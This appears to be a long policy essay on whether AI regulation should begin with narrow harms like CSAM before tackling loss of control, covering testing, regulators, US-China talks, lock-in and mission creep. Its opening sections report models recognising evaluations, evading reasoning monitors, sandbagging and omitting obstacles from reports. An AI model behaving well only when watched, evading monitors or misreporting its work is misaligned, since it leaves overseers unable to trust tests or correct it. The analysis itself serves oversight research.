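Comparing a photograph with a hash list doesn't change the photograph. Biology exams have marking keys, and uplift trials can be judged by whether cells grew or died. Testing whether a model will stay within its operators' instructions is less direct. The tester has to build a situation in which the model could misbehave, watch what it does, and assume that it would do the same in real work. Bengio and colleagues warned in 2024 that advanced systems might behave differently under evaluation, which would make that assumption wrong.

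The November system card strengthens this warning. OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being evaluated and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*).

Testers find these signs mostly in a model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September for the previous model, uses the term *verbalized metagaming* for chain-of-thought reasoning about how someone will grade or reward the model. Counting such remarks can mislead, because a model may mention a grader without changing its behaviour, or recognise a test without writing anything down.

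Good results are hard to interpret when a model may know it is being tested. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that the new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. They may have become better behaved, or they may recognise simulated workplaces more often and behave well in those. The scores alone cannot show which. In two tests, though, the new models more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. The tests can therefore still detect some failures, whatever the models recognised.

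An example with invented numbers shows how much less useful a clean test result is as evidence of safety when a model can recognise tests. Suppose a tester thinks there is a one in five chance that a model is unsafe, meaning it would misbehave in 10% of the situations it believes are real work. A safe model never misbehaves, and an unsafe one always behaves well in a test it recognises. The model passes all 100 tests that the tester runs.

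| Share of tests the model recognises | Chance that an unsafe model passes all 100 | Chance that a model which passed is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 38,000 | 1 in 150,000 |
| Half | 1 in 170 | 1 in 680 |
| 90% | 37% | 8% |
| 99% | 90% | 18% |

If the model recognises none of the tests, 100 clean results settle the question. If it recognises 99% of them, the same results barely change the tester's original estimate of 20%. The middle rows are more encouraging, because a model that recognises half of the tests can still fail the other 50. The same correction applies to the rule of thumb that *n* clean attempts put the true failure rate below about 3/*n*. Three hundred clean runs would normally support an upper limit of 1%, but if the model recognised 90% of them, only 30 count and the limit rises to 10%.

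The table is optimistic in treating a model's recognition of each test as independent of the others. Tests written by one team may share a giveaway, such as an implausible company name or a file that is too conveniently placed. A model that spots the giveaway will recognise the whole set, so running another thousand of those tests would add almost no evidence. Testers also have to estimate the share in the left-hand column, and they have no marking key for that either.

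A developer can weaken a test further by training a model on situations that resemble it. Six days after publishing the September card, OpenAI amended it to clarify which evaluations it had built after training, and how one test that offers the model a tempting shortcut relates to its training. OpenAI added that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". A regulator who receives a report showing no failures should keep that caveat in mind.

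Testers can respond by making tests harder to distinguish from real work. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI tried to forecast misbehaviour by simulating how its staff really use Codex, its coding agent. Testers can also interfere with a model's ability to recognise tests. In 2025 Anthropic suppressed activity inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 that seemed to represent being tested, and in some cases the model then misbehaved more often. Models can also be monitored in actual use, where there is no test to recognise, but this detects serious failures only after they happen. Monitoring also relies heavily on the chain of thought, so Astra's improved evasion matters as much as its test awareness.

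Biology testing has a milder version of the problem. A model could deliberately do badly on a virology exam, which researchers call *sandbagging*, but it cannot fake knowledge it lacks, so a high score is solid evidence of ability. Testers can also retrain a model to bring out abilities it may be hiding. Tests of self-improvement share these advantages, so that part of the method carries over well. In tests of conduct, a failure is solid evidence, but a pass is weaker evidence.

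### Assessors inside the companies

Expertise has carried over to loss of control better than method has. Britain's AI Security Institute, which tested a version of Claude on biology in 2024, has also evaluated GPT-6 Astra's alignment and how well people could monitor it. One institute can employ both virologists and researchers who study deceptive models, and it needs only one relationship with each developer to get them all access. But Apollo Research, which also evaluated GPT-6 Astra, and METR built their reputations by studying deception and autonomy in AI models, without starting from biological weapons.

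These outsiders used to mostly make short visits, such as METR's visit to test Claude Opus 5.5. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access much like an employee's, and compared them to the examiners whom bank regulators station inside large banks. OpenAI followed in mid-November with agreements for assessors from METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each with a set scope.

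Embedding evaluators inside a company is especially helpful when a model may recognise that it is being tested. An outsider who receives a finished model for two weeks can do little more than run tests on it. An embedded evaluator can find out how the company trained the model, whether the training resembled the tests, and what the company's own monitors caught while staff used the model. That could reveal behaviour that a staged test misses.

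The limits on publication differ:

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the access | Six METR staff | Four organisations |
| Who decides to publish | METR; Anthropic cannot veto its reports | The assessors publish independently |
| What the company can do | Require narrow redactions | Redact confidential information and request delays |
| Main restriction | Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and narrower publication rights | Each assessor works only within its agreed scope |

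A delay could matter more than a redaction, because a report published two months after a model's release may describe a model the company has already replaced.

Comparing METR to a bank examiner makes the arrangement look stronger than it is. Bank examiners get their access from the law, so a bank cannot end it by declining to renew an agreement. Their reports are usually confidential, but they go to a regulator that can order the bank to change. METR is free to tell the public what it finds but has no power to order changes. If it concluded that Anthropic had lost track of what its models were doing, it could publish that view, but it would have to rely on someone with authority to act.

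### Laws that already cover the disputed risk

The EU has the strongest legal power. A company that signs its code of practice agrees to handle loss of control and harmful manipulation by the same procedure as weapons and cyberattacks. The company describes how the harm could occur, tests the model, sets risk tiers in advance and decides before release whether its safeguards keep the risk acceptable. It must normally also use independent evaluators. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused when the code opened for signature in 2025, but the underlying duties in the AI Act apply to every developer of a sufficiently powerful model. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers that breach these duties and, if necessary, restrict a model or have it withdrawn.

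Some of the four risks are harder to assess than others, even under a common procedure. A company can fill in the tiers for biology with planning tasks and expert ratings. But for loss of control it has to choose a measurement, and the obvious one is less reliable when a model can tell it is being tested. A regulator could confirm that two companies followed every step and still learn little about which model was safer to release.

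American state laws mostly require disclosure. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, which include expert-level help with weapons and a model that evades its developer's control. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation, but the law does not let an official stop a release because a model seems hard to control. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and effective 1 January 2027, also focuses on published safety plans and reports.

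The EU's code and SB 53 each covered both a widely agreed harm, biological weapons, and a disputed risk, loss of control, from the start. None of these rules began with biological weapons and expanded later. That is encouraging for anyone who wants the law to address loss of control, but it counts against the idea that a pilot case has to come first. Including biological weapons may still have helped by making the list of risks look respectable. A legislator who doubted that machines could escape control could vote for SB 53 because of its weapons clause, which is much like the agreement without shared reasons that Stix and Maas described.

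### Reporting incidents

The reporting duty looked like the easiest technique to transfer, and legislators have indeed copied it quickly. The rules agree on the basic idea and on little else:

| Rule | Who receives the report | Deadline | What brings in loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Serious harm, or a serious security breach such as a model copying its own weights out of the company |
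| SB 53 | California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours to a suitable authority if life is in imminent danger | Death or injury from loss of control, or deception of the developer outside a test |
| RAISE Act | New York State, with a new office in its financial services department | 72 hours | Largely follows California |

("Weights" are the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who has them can run a copy.)

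A CSAM report includes a file that an analyst can judge, whereas a report about loss of control will include logs, a developer's explanation and probably a dispute over whether the model malfunctioned, misunderstood its instructions or worked around them. Emergency officials are not an obvious choice to settle that dispute. They may also receive too few reports to build up the experience that NCMEC's analysts get from millions.

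Incident reports also help other companies less than hashes do. When NCMEC adds a hash, dozens of companies can block the same picture. A California incident report protects other companies only if someone works out the cause and circulates it, and the law keeps individual reports out of public records. From 2027 the state will publish an anonymised yearly summary, which is slow when developers release models every few weeks. A clearinghouse for AI incidents would have to interpret more than the CSAM clearinghouses do, and work faster.

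### Persuasion as a second test

Large-scale persuasion almost reverses the pattern. Testers can measure it well. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) had 19 models discuss political issues with nearly 77,000 people in Britain and compared the participants' views with those of a control group. Methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. Because the outcome measured is people's views, it matters less whether a model recognises the experiment, although a model could still deliberately be less persuasive.

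It is hard to decide which persuasion to forbid. Persuasion is the purpose of election campaigns, advertising and much of medicine, and a sound argument could produce the same measured shift in opinion as a fabricated statistic. The EU's code is meant to separate the two by referring to strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour, and to the targeting of large populations or people with important decisions to make. An official still has to decide whether a given political message distorts people's beliefs or behaviour.

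Legal powers are divided in the same way. The AI Act already bans manipulative AI techniques that distort people's behaviour and cause significant harm, in the same article as the new bans on sexual imagery. In the United States, free speech law would make a general limit on persuasive political messages very hard to defend. Companies can exchange information about fake accounts and covert campaigns, where they can look for deception about who is speaking. But a body that judged whether the persuasion itself was acceptable would require a kind of trust that virologists and image analysts have never needed.

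### The US-China talks as a live test

In 2026 the United States and China tried something close to the pilot-case strategy. After President Trump visited Beijing in May, the two governments agreed to hold talks on AI. According to Semafor, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the aim was to develop best practices to "make sure nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models". The two rivals share this narrow interest because neither wants a terrorist group to have a model that can find vulnerabilities in its power grid.

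A broader attempt had already gone badly in Geneva in 2024, when American technical experts came to discuss the most extreme risks and met Chinese foreign policy officials who wanted export controls lifted (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). Later that year, however, the American and Chinese presidents affirmed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons.

In the newsletter article *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, Chinese specialists differed over how far the new talks should go. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University thought a sweeping framework unrealistic and recommended narrow issues, such as exchanges on safety testing. Sun Chenghao, also at Tsinghua, and Cai Cuihong of Fudan University included loss of control among the topics. Cai added that China would not accept risk assessments that Washington had defined alone. In *Ahead of Beijing*,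 Kelly, Beall and Elmgren (2026) describe travelling to China shortly before the summit to make the American case about loss of control. They had hoped to find a basis for structured dialogue and came back believing there was one.

The agenda did widen. The two countries held their first exchange in September under their trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month, when President Xi visited Washington, the governments announced a continuing dialogue on risks and benefits and a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements. The American announcement refers throughout to "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred name for AI, while the Chinese one refers to AI. The choice of name is partly a matter of taste, but both governments need to know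 which systems the incident channel covers.

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes reported that a week later neither government had publicly explained who would staff the incident channel, what would count as an incident or what should follow an alert. It cites Christopher LaRoche's argument in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that, without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

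The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said they had agreed that it was good to have "at least minimum guardrails", then added that "we didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The next day Bessent described a more specific understanding that no major military operation should start without a human involved, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

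That understanding is the clearest extension in the sequence. In 2024 the two countries affirmed human control over nuclear weapons, probably the least disputed limit proposed for AI, and two years later they applied a similar principle to other major military action. The understanding bears on loss of control because it concerns what people may hand over to machines. But it comes from one side's account of a conversation, it includes no way to verify compliance, and "involved" could describe a general who studies a plan for a day or an officer who presses a button to follow an on-screen recommendation.

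From May to November, the subject of the talks moved from terrorists' access to models to how governments use their own models. This was much faster than the century that disease control took, but the talks had built almost nothing that could be extended. It also does not look like Haas's spillover, because the leaders added topics to their discussions without a working scheme having exposed a gap that forced them to.

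### Best practices or binding limits

In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (Brookings Institution, 2026), MacCarthy and Schonander argue for keeping the talks small. They want technical experts to share ways of finding and reducing a short list of dangers: cyberattacks, help with weapons, and reliability failures that could cause catastrophic harm to critical infrastructure. Neither side would make its own precautions conditional on the other's. Export controls and Chinese access to American models would stay off the agenda, and red lines might follow once the two sides had rebuilt some trust. They offer the 2024 nuclear statement as a model because each country already thought the restraint wise for its own reasons.

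Their list covers part of loss of control without using the term. Experts who would disagree about whether AI might escape human control can still discuss defective code in a power station, and the proposed exchanges on mitigation include alignment and ways to keep models inside safe environments. Keeping AI safety separate from trade disputes also looks more workable than it might have, since the leaders still discussed it in Shenzhen three days after the United States tightened restrictions on advanced AI chips.

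The proposal is weaker on the original aim. MacCarthy and Schonander would let the experts discuss the security of open models but would not press China to restrict them, although almost all Chinese models are open for anyone to download. Once a model is published, nobody can keep it from non-state actors. The talks could make open models safer to publish, but MacCarthy and Schonander admit that nobody has yet solved the technical problem of how to do this.

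Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants safety agreements that would probably constrain Chinese AI development and modestly constrain American capabilities. MacCarthy and Schonander are arguing partly against him. The industry analyst Paul Triolo proposes a middle course, in which the governments would define red lines in areas such as AI-enabled cyber operations, biosecurity and military escalation.

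The argument for binding limits is strongest where competition itself creates the danger. A government gains from protecting its laboratories against theft whatever its rival does, so shared advice may be enough. But a government that alone slows development of a model nobody can reliably control may lose its lead and still face the danger from abroad. It has a reason to slow down only if its rival does too, and MacCarthy and Schonander rule out that kind of bargain. Their proposed exchange would be deliberately shallow by the standard of Downs and colleagues. Years of meetings would show that both countries like receiving useful information, but would give little idea of whether either could keep a promise it had reason to break.

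Those who want limits on training or use also need a way to detect cheating, and models' awareness of being tested makes it harder to show what even a willing developer has built. Agreeing on limits is also politically difficult. In October, China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, called for China and the United States to discuss globally applicable rules, according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). In Shenzhen, Trump opposed global regulation that could constrain the technology, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

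The two presidents are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. If each side named an office for its end of the incident channel and they agreed on a written test for when to use it, the results would be modest, but they would be the first parts of this arrangement that anyone could later extend.

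## Lock-in: when an institution keeps the shape of its first case

An institution that people can extend may also be hard to replace with a better one. Social scientists call this *path dependence*. In the strict sense of the term, each step in one direction makes it harder to change to another, so an early choice can outlast the reasons for it.

### How sensible choices lead to the weaker design

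W. Brian Arthur (1983) studied technologies that become more useful as more people adopt them in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*. The same reasoning applies to regulators. Suppose regulators in several countries choose in turn between two designs. Design A finds forbidden items, as a hash list does, and design B tests whole systems. Each design improves with use because newcomers can copy procedures and hire trained staff. In invented units, A is worth 10 + 2*n* to a new adopter and B is worth 4 + 4*n*, where *n* is the number of earlier adopters of the same design.

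| Adopter | A, after everyone before chose A | B, at that moment | B, if everyone before had chosen B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 10 | 4 | 4 |
| 2nd | 12 | 4 | 8 |
| 3rd | 14 | 4 | 12 |
| 4th | 16 | 4 | 16 |
| 5th | 18 | 4 | 20 |
| 8th | 24 | 4 | 32 |

The first regulator chooses A, which makes A more attractive to the second, and so on. If the first four had chosen B instead, B would be worth 20 to the fifth, compared with 18 for A. But nobody has tried B, so it is still worth only 4. The group ends up with the weaker design even though each regulator chose sensibly.

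The loss appears only with the eighth adopter. Seven adopters would gain 112 units in total from either design, but eight would gain 144 from B and 136 from the other. If an institution will be copied only a few times before it is abolished, its founders need not worry much about lock-in.

A sponsor who wanted regulators to choose B would need about 8 units at the start. Slightly more than 6 would persuade the first regulator and slightly more than 2 the second. B would then be worth 12 and A 10, so later regulators would choose B without the sponsor's help. If the sponsor waited until four regulators had chosen A, persuading the next four would take about 14, 10, 6 and 2 units, or 32 in all, about four times as much.

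In Arthur's fuller model, adopters have different tastes and arrive in an unpredictable order. Suppose half the regulators prefer A by 4 units, half prefer B by 4, and each earlier adopter of a design adds one unit to its value. Once A is five adopters ahead, even the regulators who prefer B do better with A, and everyone chooses it from then on. Which design gets that lead depends on chance, so in AI policy the timing of a scandal could easily matter as much as the merits of the rules.

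Arthur thought the most common real case was simpler. People adopt a technology because it suits conditions at the time, and when conditions change, too much has been built around it to switch easily. His examples include the narrow gauge of British railways. Hash matching has a similar history, since it suited a trade in old photographs better than it suits images from AI generators.

Unlike the adopters in Arthur's model, governments can at least try to wait and to consider who will choose after them, but this foresight may not help. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) found that rational expectations about other people's later choices can make lock-in worse, presumably because everyone wants to back the likely winner.

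### Why governments find it harder to change course

Paul Pierson argued in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (2000) that politics is especially prone to lock-in. He took four causes from Arthur: high set-up costs, learning through use, the benefit of doing what others do, and the expectation that a design will prevail. The CSAM system has all four. NCMEC's analysts spent years building a hash list and getting better at it, every company that joins makes each new hash more useful, and a new platform can assume that regulators will expect it to match hashes.

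The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis had objected that avoidable mistakes of this kind are rare in markets, because an investor who sees that a technology will be better in the long run can make money by supporting it through its poor early years. They did not think it reasonable to call a result inefficient if nobody could have known better at the time.

Pierson accepted that this argument applied to companies to some extent but thought it applied little to governments. Nobody can patent a better regulator or raise venture capital for one. Political results are also hard to measure, so a bad design may survive because nobody can show that it is bad. A politician who faces an election in two years takes on the difficulty of switching now, while a successor gets the benefit. Pierson quotes David Stockman, President Reagan's budget director, who in 1981 refused to spend political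 capital on "some other guy's problem" in 2010.

Founders may also make an institution hard to change on purpose, to protect it from opponents who might win the next election, but this also stops the founders from improving it. Governments can sometimes order everyone to switch at once, as Britain did with metric units, but Pierson thinks this works best where switching takes little effort and the main difficulty is coordination.

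### Four ways to get stuck

Technical lock-in happens when an institution keeps relying on tools built for its first case. A list of forbidden files, for example, doesn't help anyone predict what an AI system might do next, even after decades of additions. Legal lock-in happens when legislators write an institution's powers for one harm. This is why Ofcom could investigate X over Grok's pictures but could not investigate the separate Grok service.

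Organisational lock-in comes from staff and supporters. An institution hires people who are good at its first task, and those people then advise on what it should do next. An analyst who has spent ten years on hash lists will sincerely see new problems as ones that hash lists can help with. Outside supporters have a similar effect, since a charity that campaigned for the first rule will want the budget spent on it. GIFCT's early focus on Islamist groups shows how long a starting point can last, though the founders' choice of the UN list contributed as much as the staff did.

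Political lock-in can happen even when the institution is well designed. Leaders take credit for the easy case and drop the hard one, as Leicht expects with narrow child-safety laws. This is the most serious of the four kinds of lock-in for the pilot-case strategy, because fixing the other three requires a legislature that still wants to buy new tools, amend a statute or pay for new staff. Decisions in Brussels, Washington and London during 2025 and 2026 give some evidence of how often political lock-in happens.

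### The bargain in Brussels

The 2026 EU regulation that banned AI systems for making CSAM and NCII also postponed a large part of the AI Act. The delay mostly affects "high-risk" systems, such as those that help select job applicants, grade students or guide the police. Their developers will have to manage risks, keep records and allow for human oversight.

| Rules | Original start | Start after the amendment |
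|---|---|---|
| High-risk systems used on their own, as in hiring or policing | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| High-risk systems built into regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2027 | August 2028 |
| Bans on systems that make sexual imagery | None | December 2026 |
| General-purpose AI models | August 2025 | Unchanged |

In the regulation's preamble, the European Union gives practical reasons for the delay. The technical standards for companies and many of the national authorities meant to supervise them were late. The European Commission's *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* (2026) adds a political reason, that simpler rules would make Europe more competitive.

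Critics accept that the preparations were late but disagree with the remedy. *The AI Omnibus* (2026), from the digital rights network EDRi and eight other organisations, argues that the Commission should have supplied guidance and money instead of reopening the law. It also points out that the delay rewards companies for selling early. A high-risk system that goes on the market before the new date can largely escape the duties unless its developer changes it substantially, and the preamble extends this to later copies of the same model. Part of the AI Act's delay could therefore become permanent for some products.

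The regulation postponed duties and added the bans, but the order of events makes it unlikely that anyone traded one for the other. The Commission proposed the delay on 19 November 2025, about six weeks before Grok began generating undressed images of people on X, and its proposal contained no ban. According to the European Parliament's research service (EPRS, 2026), the member states' governments added bans to their position on 13 March. Later that month, Parliament voted 569 to 45 to adopt its own position, which included both the delay and a ban on undressing tools (European Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence Act*). Both sides therefore wanted both measures before they began negotiating with each other.

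A smaller trade does seem to have taken place inside Parliament. Caroli (2026), in *What the EU AI Omnibus Deal Changes for the AI Act*, writes that the left, which was in the minority, concentrated its bargaining power on the ban and gave way to the right on industry's demands. The right wanted to take AI in 12 kinds of regulated product, including toys and medical devices, out of the Act's main framework. The left counted on the Commission and member states to block this, but the plan nearly failed when Germany's chancellor, Friedrich Merz, lobbied for the exemption and talks broke down in late April. In the final deal only machinery left the framework, and the Commission must write comparable safety requirements for it by August 2028.

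If Caroli is right, the left got the ban mainly by accepting a weaker bargaining position on industrial AI. The ban's supporters do not accept even that. Greens/EFA's *AI trilogue* (2026), from the Green group in Parliament, describes industry lobbying as having threatened the ban, and credits the negotiations with protecting the rules for models such as ChatGPT.

EDRi also charges that a headline ban made a deregulatory package look protective of people's rights. The politicians did present the two together. In European Parliament's *AI Act*, Arba Kokalari, who co-led Parliament's negotiations, praises the "pause button", the cuts in red tape and the ban on CSAM generators in a single statement. But the ban did not make the final package popular. It passed in June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, and had far fewer votes in favour than Parliament's own version had won in March.

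The better evidence for political lock-in is what legislators left for later when they acted, within months, on the harm that had filled the news. Article 112 of the AI Act already provides for a yearly review of the list of banned practices. EDRi argues that legislators should have used that procedure, with proper consultation, and that other gaps needed attention too. Police and border authorities may still use AI that claims to read emotions, and European companies may still export systems they cannot sell at home.

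However, none of this affected the EU's main rules on loss of control. Those rules are among the duties on general-purpose models, and the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* confirms that these duties continued without a break. The delay affected protections for people such as job applicants, who face harms that are less remote than extinction but also less shocking than child abuse.

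### Child safety as an exemption in Washington

American politicians have separated the easy case from the rest more openly. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. To win over sceptical senators, Ted Cruz and Marsha Blackburn drafted a five-year version that exempted state laws on children's online safety and CSAM, among others, provided those laws did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. Blackburn abandoned the compromise because she thought it would still let technology companies exploit children. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the whole provision.

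That vote counts against the lock-in argument. Campaigners for children thought the exemption was too weak and helped defeat the entire measure, which also left states free to legislate on other risks. Less than three months later, California passed SB 53, which includes provisions on loss of control.

The White House tried again on 11 December 2025, with a clearer exemption. President Trump signed an executive order requiring officials to draft a federal law that would override conflicting state laws on AI, except those on child safety, data-centre infrastructure or a state's own use of AI. The order also set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state laws in court, and the section on the task force contains no exemption for child safety.

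The administration argued that 50 sets of rules would be hard to follow, especially for small companies, and that one state should not in effect regulate the whole country. Both arguments are serious, and a federal law with strong safety duties would address them. Critics replied that Congress had passed no such law, so overriding the states would leave nothing in place. The exemptions did not cover SB 53 or New York's RAISE Act. A draft order that reporters obtained in November criticised SB 53 for resting on speculation about catastrophe, but the signed version named only a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination.

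An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and New York's governor signed the RAISE Act later that month. But the order shows how political lock-in could work. Child-safety campaigners helped defeat the broader measure in July because it threatened laws they cared about. If child-safety laws are reliably exempt, those campaigners have less reason to fight the next such measure, and people who want rules on loss of control would lose an ally with far more public support than they have.

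### Two institutes with new names

In February 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said it would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, including weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. He also gave it a new team on criminal misuse, run jointly with the Home Office. The institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The government wanted people to use AI more to help the economy grow, and it presented the change as a way to protect citizens so that they would have the confidence to do so. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research group, objected to dropping the work on bias.

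The institute kept working on loss of control after the change. In July 2025 it announced an international fund of about £15 million for research on *alignment*, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend, and it has since tested GPT-6 Astra's alignment. So Britain added a harm that everyone condemns, kept the disputed catastrophic risk, and dropped bias, a present-day harm that people disagree about how to define and remedy.

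In June 2025 the United States renamed its own AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, complained that people had used national security as an excuse for censorship and regulation. He told the centre to work with companies on voluntary standards, resist burdensome foreign rules and evaluate "demonstrable risks". His examples included cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, but not loss of control. Critics saw the new name as a retreat from safety. The following month, though, the administration's AI Action Plan gave the centre a role in a research programme on understanding and controlling AI systems.

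If "demonstrable" means that officials can study a risk only after someone has demonstrated it, an institute will spend its time on harms that people already agree about. An official could still reasonably defend the word, because public money is limited and there is a strong case for spending it on demonstrated dangers.

Both institutes started with broad remits, which their governments later narrowed, in the American case after a change of president, so neither is a case of starting with a narrow harm and failing to grow. Their histories show that politicians under pressure prefer harms that people already agree on, but not that success with an easy case caused anyone to abandon a hard one.

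### Does one worry push out another?

The best experiment on competition between AI risks tests the opposite concern, long held by some researchers and campaigners, that talk of extinction distracts people from harms AI is already doing. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three online survey experiments in the United States and Britain, and published their plans in advance. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* quotes Hoes as saying that the total sample was 10,800. Participants read news headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, its immediate harms (such as bias and misinformation), or its benefits, then rated how much various risks worried them.

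People were much more worried about immediate harms than about extinction, regardless of what they had read. Headlines about catastrophe made them more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms. In a University of Zurich announcement, Hoes concludes that discussing long-term risks does not automatically draw attention away from present problems.

This is good evidence on whether attention to catastrophic risks displaces worry about immediate harms, but it doesn't show that attention to CSAM cannot displace attention to loss of control. Worry about immediate harms was already high, so a few headlines may have had little chance to shift it. Worry about catastrophe is weaker and might be easier to displace. Some participants read only about immediate harms, so the same data could help test this, but the published conclusions are about the opposite effect.

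Political lock-in involves legislative time as well as worry. People can worry about several things at once, but a parliamentary committee has a fixed number of sitting days. The strategy's supporters need an experiment that tells some participants that the government has just passed a law against sexual deepfakes, then asks all of them whether they support rules on advanced AI. No published study seems to have done this.

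The closest evidence comes from climate research. In 2019 David Hagmann, Emily Ho and George Loewenstein published six experiments, one of them with people involved in policymaking. Participants were less likely to support a carbon tax when they could also choose a cheap, mild measure that enrolled households in green electricity unless they opted out. The researchers thought the mild measure gave people false hope of solving the problem without much cost. When they told participants how little it would achieve, the effect disappeared, and support for the mild measure did not fall. The effect may be smaller for a law against deepfakes, because it is not a weak substitute for controlling advanced AI in the way that green electricity is for a carbon tax. Still, explaining a measure's limits takes little effort, and a minister who announces a narrow law could say plainly which risks it does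 not address.

### Whether a narrow institution is better than none

Supporters of pilot cases can accept most of this and reply that a narrow institution is still better than nothing. The invented example partly supports them. If the alternative to design A was no regulator, the first adopter gained 10 units and lost nothing. Even if B was available, A did at least as well in total for the first seven adopters. Victims of abuse also have a claim to help now, whether or not the institution that helps them can later govern something else.

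The reply is weaker where a broader measure had a real chance of passing. SB 53 covered weapons and loss of control from the start, so a narrow law in its place would have been worse. Supporters of a pilot case should therefore be able to say what they think would have happened without it.

Founders can also design the institution to reduce the risk of lock-in, for example with a review clause that makes legislators reconsider its scope on a fixed date. The AI Act has such a clause for its list of banned practices, but legislators added the 2026 bans through a separate bill and left other gaps open. A duty to review therefore does not guarantee that changes will come through the review or cover the whole list.

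An expiry date is stronger because the scheme ends unless someone renews it, but it can also interrupt work that people depend on. The EU's temporary rules that let companies voluntarily scan for CSAM lapsed before legislators restored them in July 2026, and INHOPE reports that they will now run only until April 2028. For most institutions, it may be better to let the power continue but require a public vote on its scope.

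Hiring permanent staff for their knowledge of methods helps reduce organisational lock-in. A testing body needs virologists for its first case, but if its permanent staff are mainly experts in experiments, statistics and computer security, it can bring in different specialists for the next one. In the invented example, suppose each regulator that adopts A also makes B 3 units more useful, compared with the 4 units added by a regulator that adopts B. B is then worth 4 + 3*n* after *n* regulators have chosen A, and the eighth regulator switches without any subsidy because B is worth 25 and A only 24. If each adopter of A adds 2 units or less to B, no regulator ever switches. Some shared experience is therefore not enough, and founders have to choose first tasks from which their staff will learn a good deal about the later ones.

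Legislators can deal with legal lock-in by giving an institution general powers that it uses narrowly at first. The EU did something like this when it gave its AI Office general powers of market supervision over the AI systems the office is responsible for. If legislators add another ban, the office can enforce it with the powers it already has. But powers broad enough to prevent lock-in also make it easier for officials to move on to new targets without asking anyone.

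## Mission creep: when powers spread without new consent

Critics most often cite the removal of child sexual abuse material as their example of mission creep. Companies and governments have since used the same methods against terrorist propaganda, pirated films and political opposition.

### How a narrow tool widens

The US law professor Danielle Citron named this problem *censorship creep*. *Extremist Speech, Compelled Conformity, and Censorship Creep* (Citron, 2018) examined what technology companies did after the terrorist attacks in Europe in late 2015. In an earlier policy paper for the Cato Institute, Citron recounted how EU regulators had threatened the companies with very large fines and possible criminal penalties unless they quickly removed extremist and hateful content. The largest companies promised the European Commission that they would respond to reports of hate speech within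 24 hours, and announced the shared hash database that GIFCT now runs. European lawmakers soon pressed them to ban "fake news" as well.

*Extremist Speech and Compelled Conformity*, AcaWiki's summary of Citron's article, lists vague definitions and shared systems among the causes of creep. Officials can stretch a word like "extremist" to cover speech they dislike, and a hash database then spreads one company's decision to many others. Citron also objected that the companies made the change by rewriting their terms of service, which apply worldwide. As a result, companies under pressure from Brussels could remove a post in Ohio without a court ruling.

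Douek (2020), in *The Rise of Content Cartels*, was more concerned with companies acting together. The legal scholar evelyn douek defined a *content cartel* as an arrangement between platforms to remove content or users without adequate oversight. Her account of the CSAM system has the heading "The Pilot", and she thought its history would repeat itself:

1. People identify a serious threat that companies could fight better together.
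2. Critics warn that a central blocking system endangers free speech.
3. The threat seems grave enough to override the warning, provided the scheme stays narrow.
4. Supporters cite the scheme's success as a reason to build another for a harm that is harder to define.

Her best evidence for the last step comes from the supporters' own writing. A US Senate report on Russian influence campaigns offered NCMEC as a model for cooperation between companies and government, and a New York University report on disinformation cited PhotoDNA and GIFCT. She also showed that officials can badly misjudge less clear-cut cases. In April 2019, a French government unit asked the Internet Archive to remove more than 500 addresses as terrorist propaganda, including a page of out-of-copyright books and a collection of Grateful Dead concerts.

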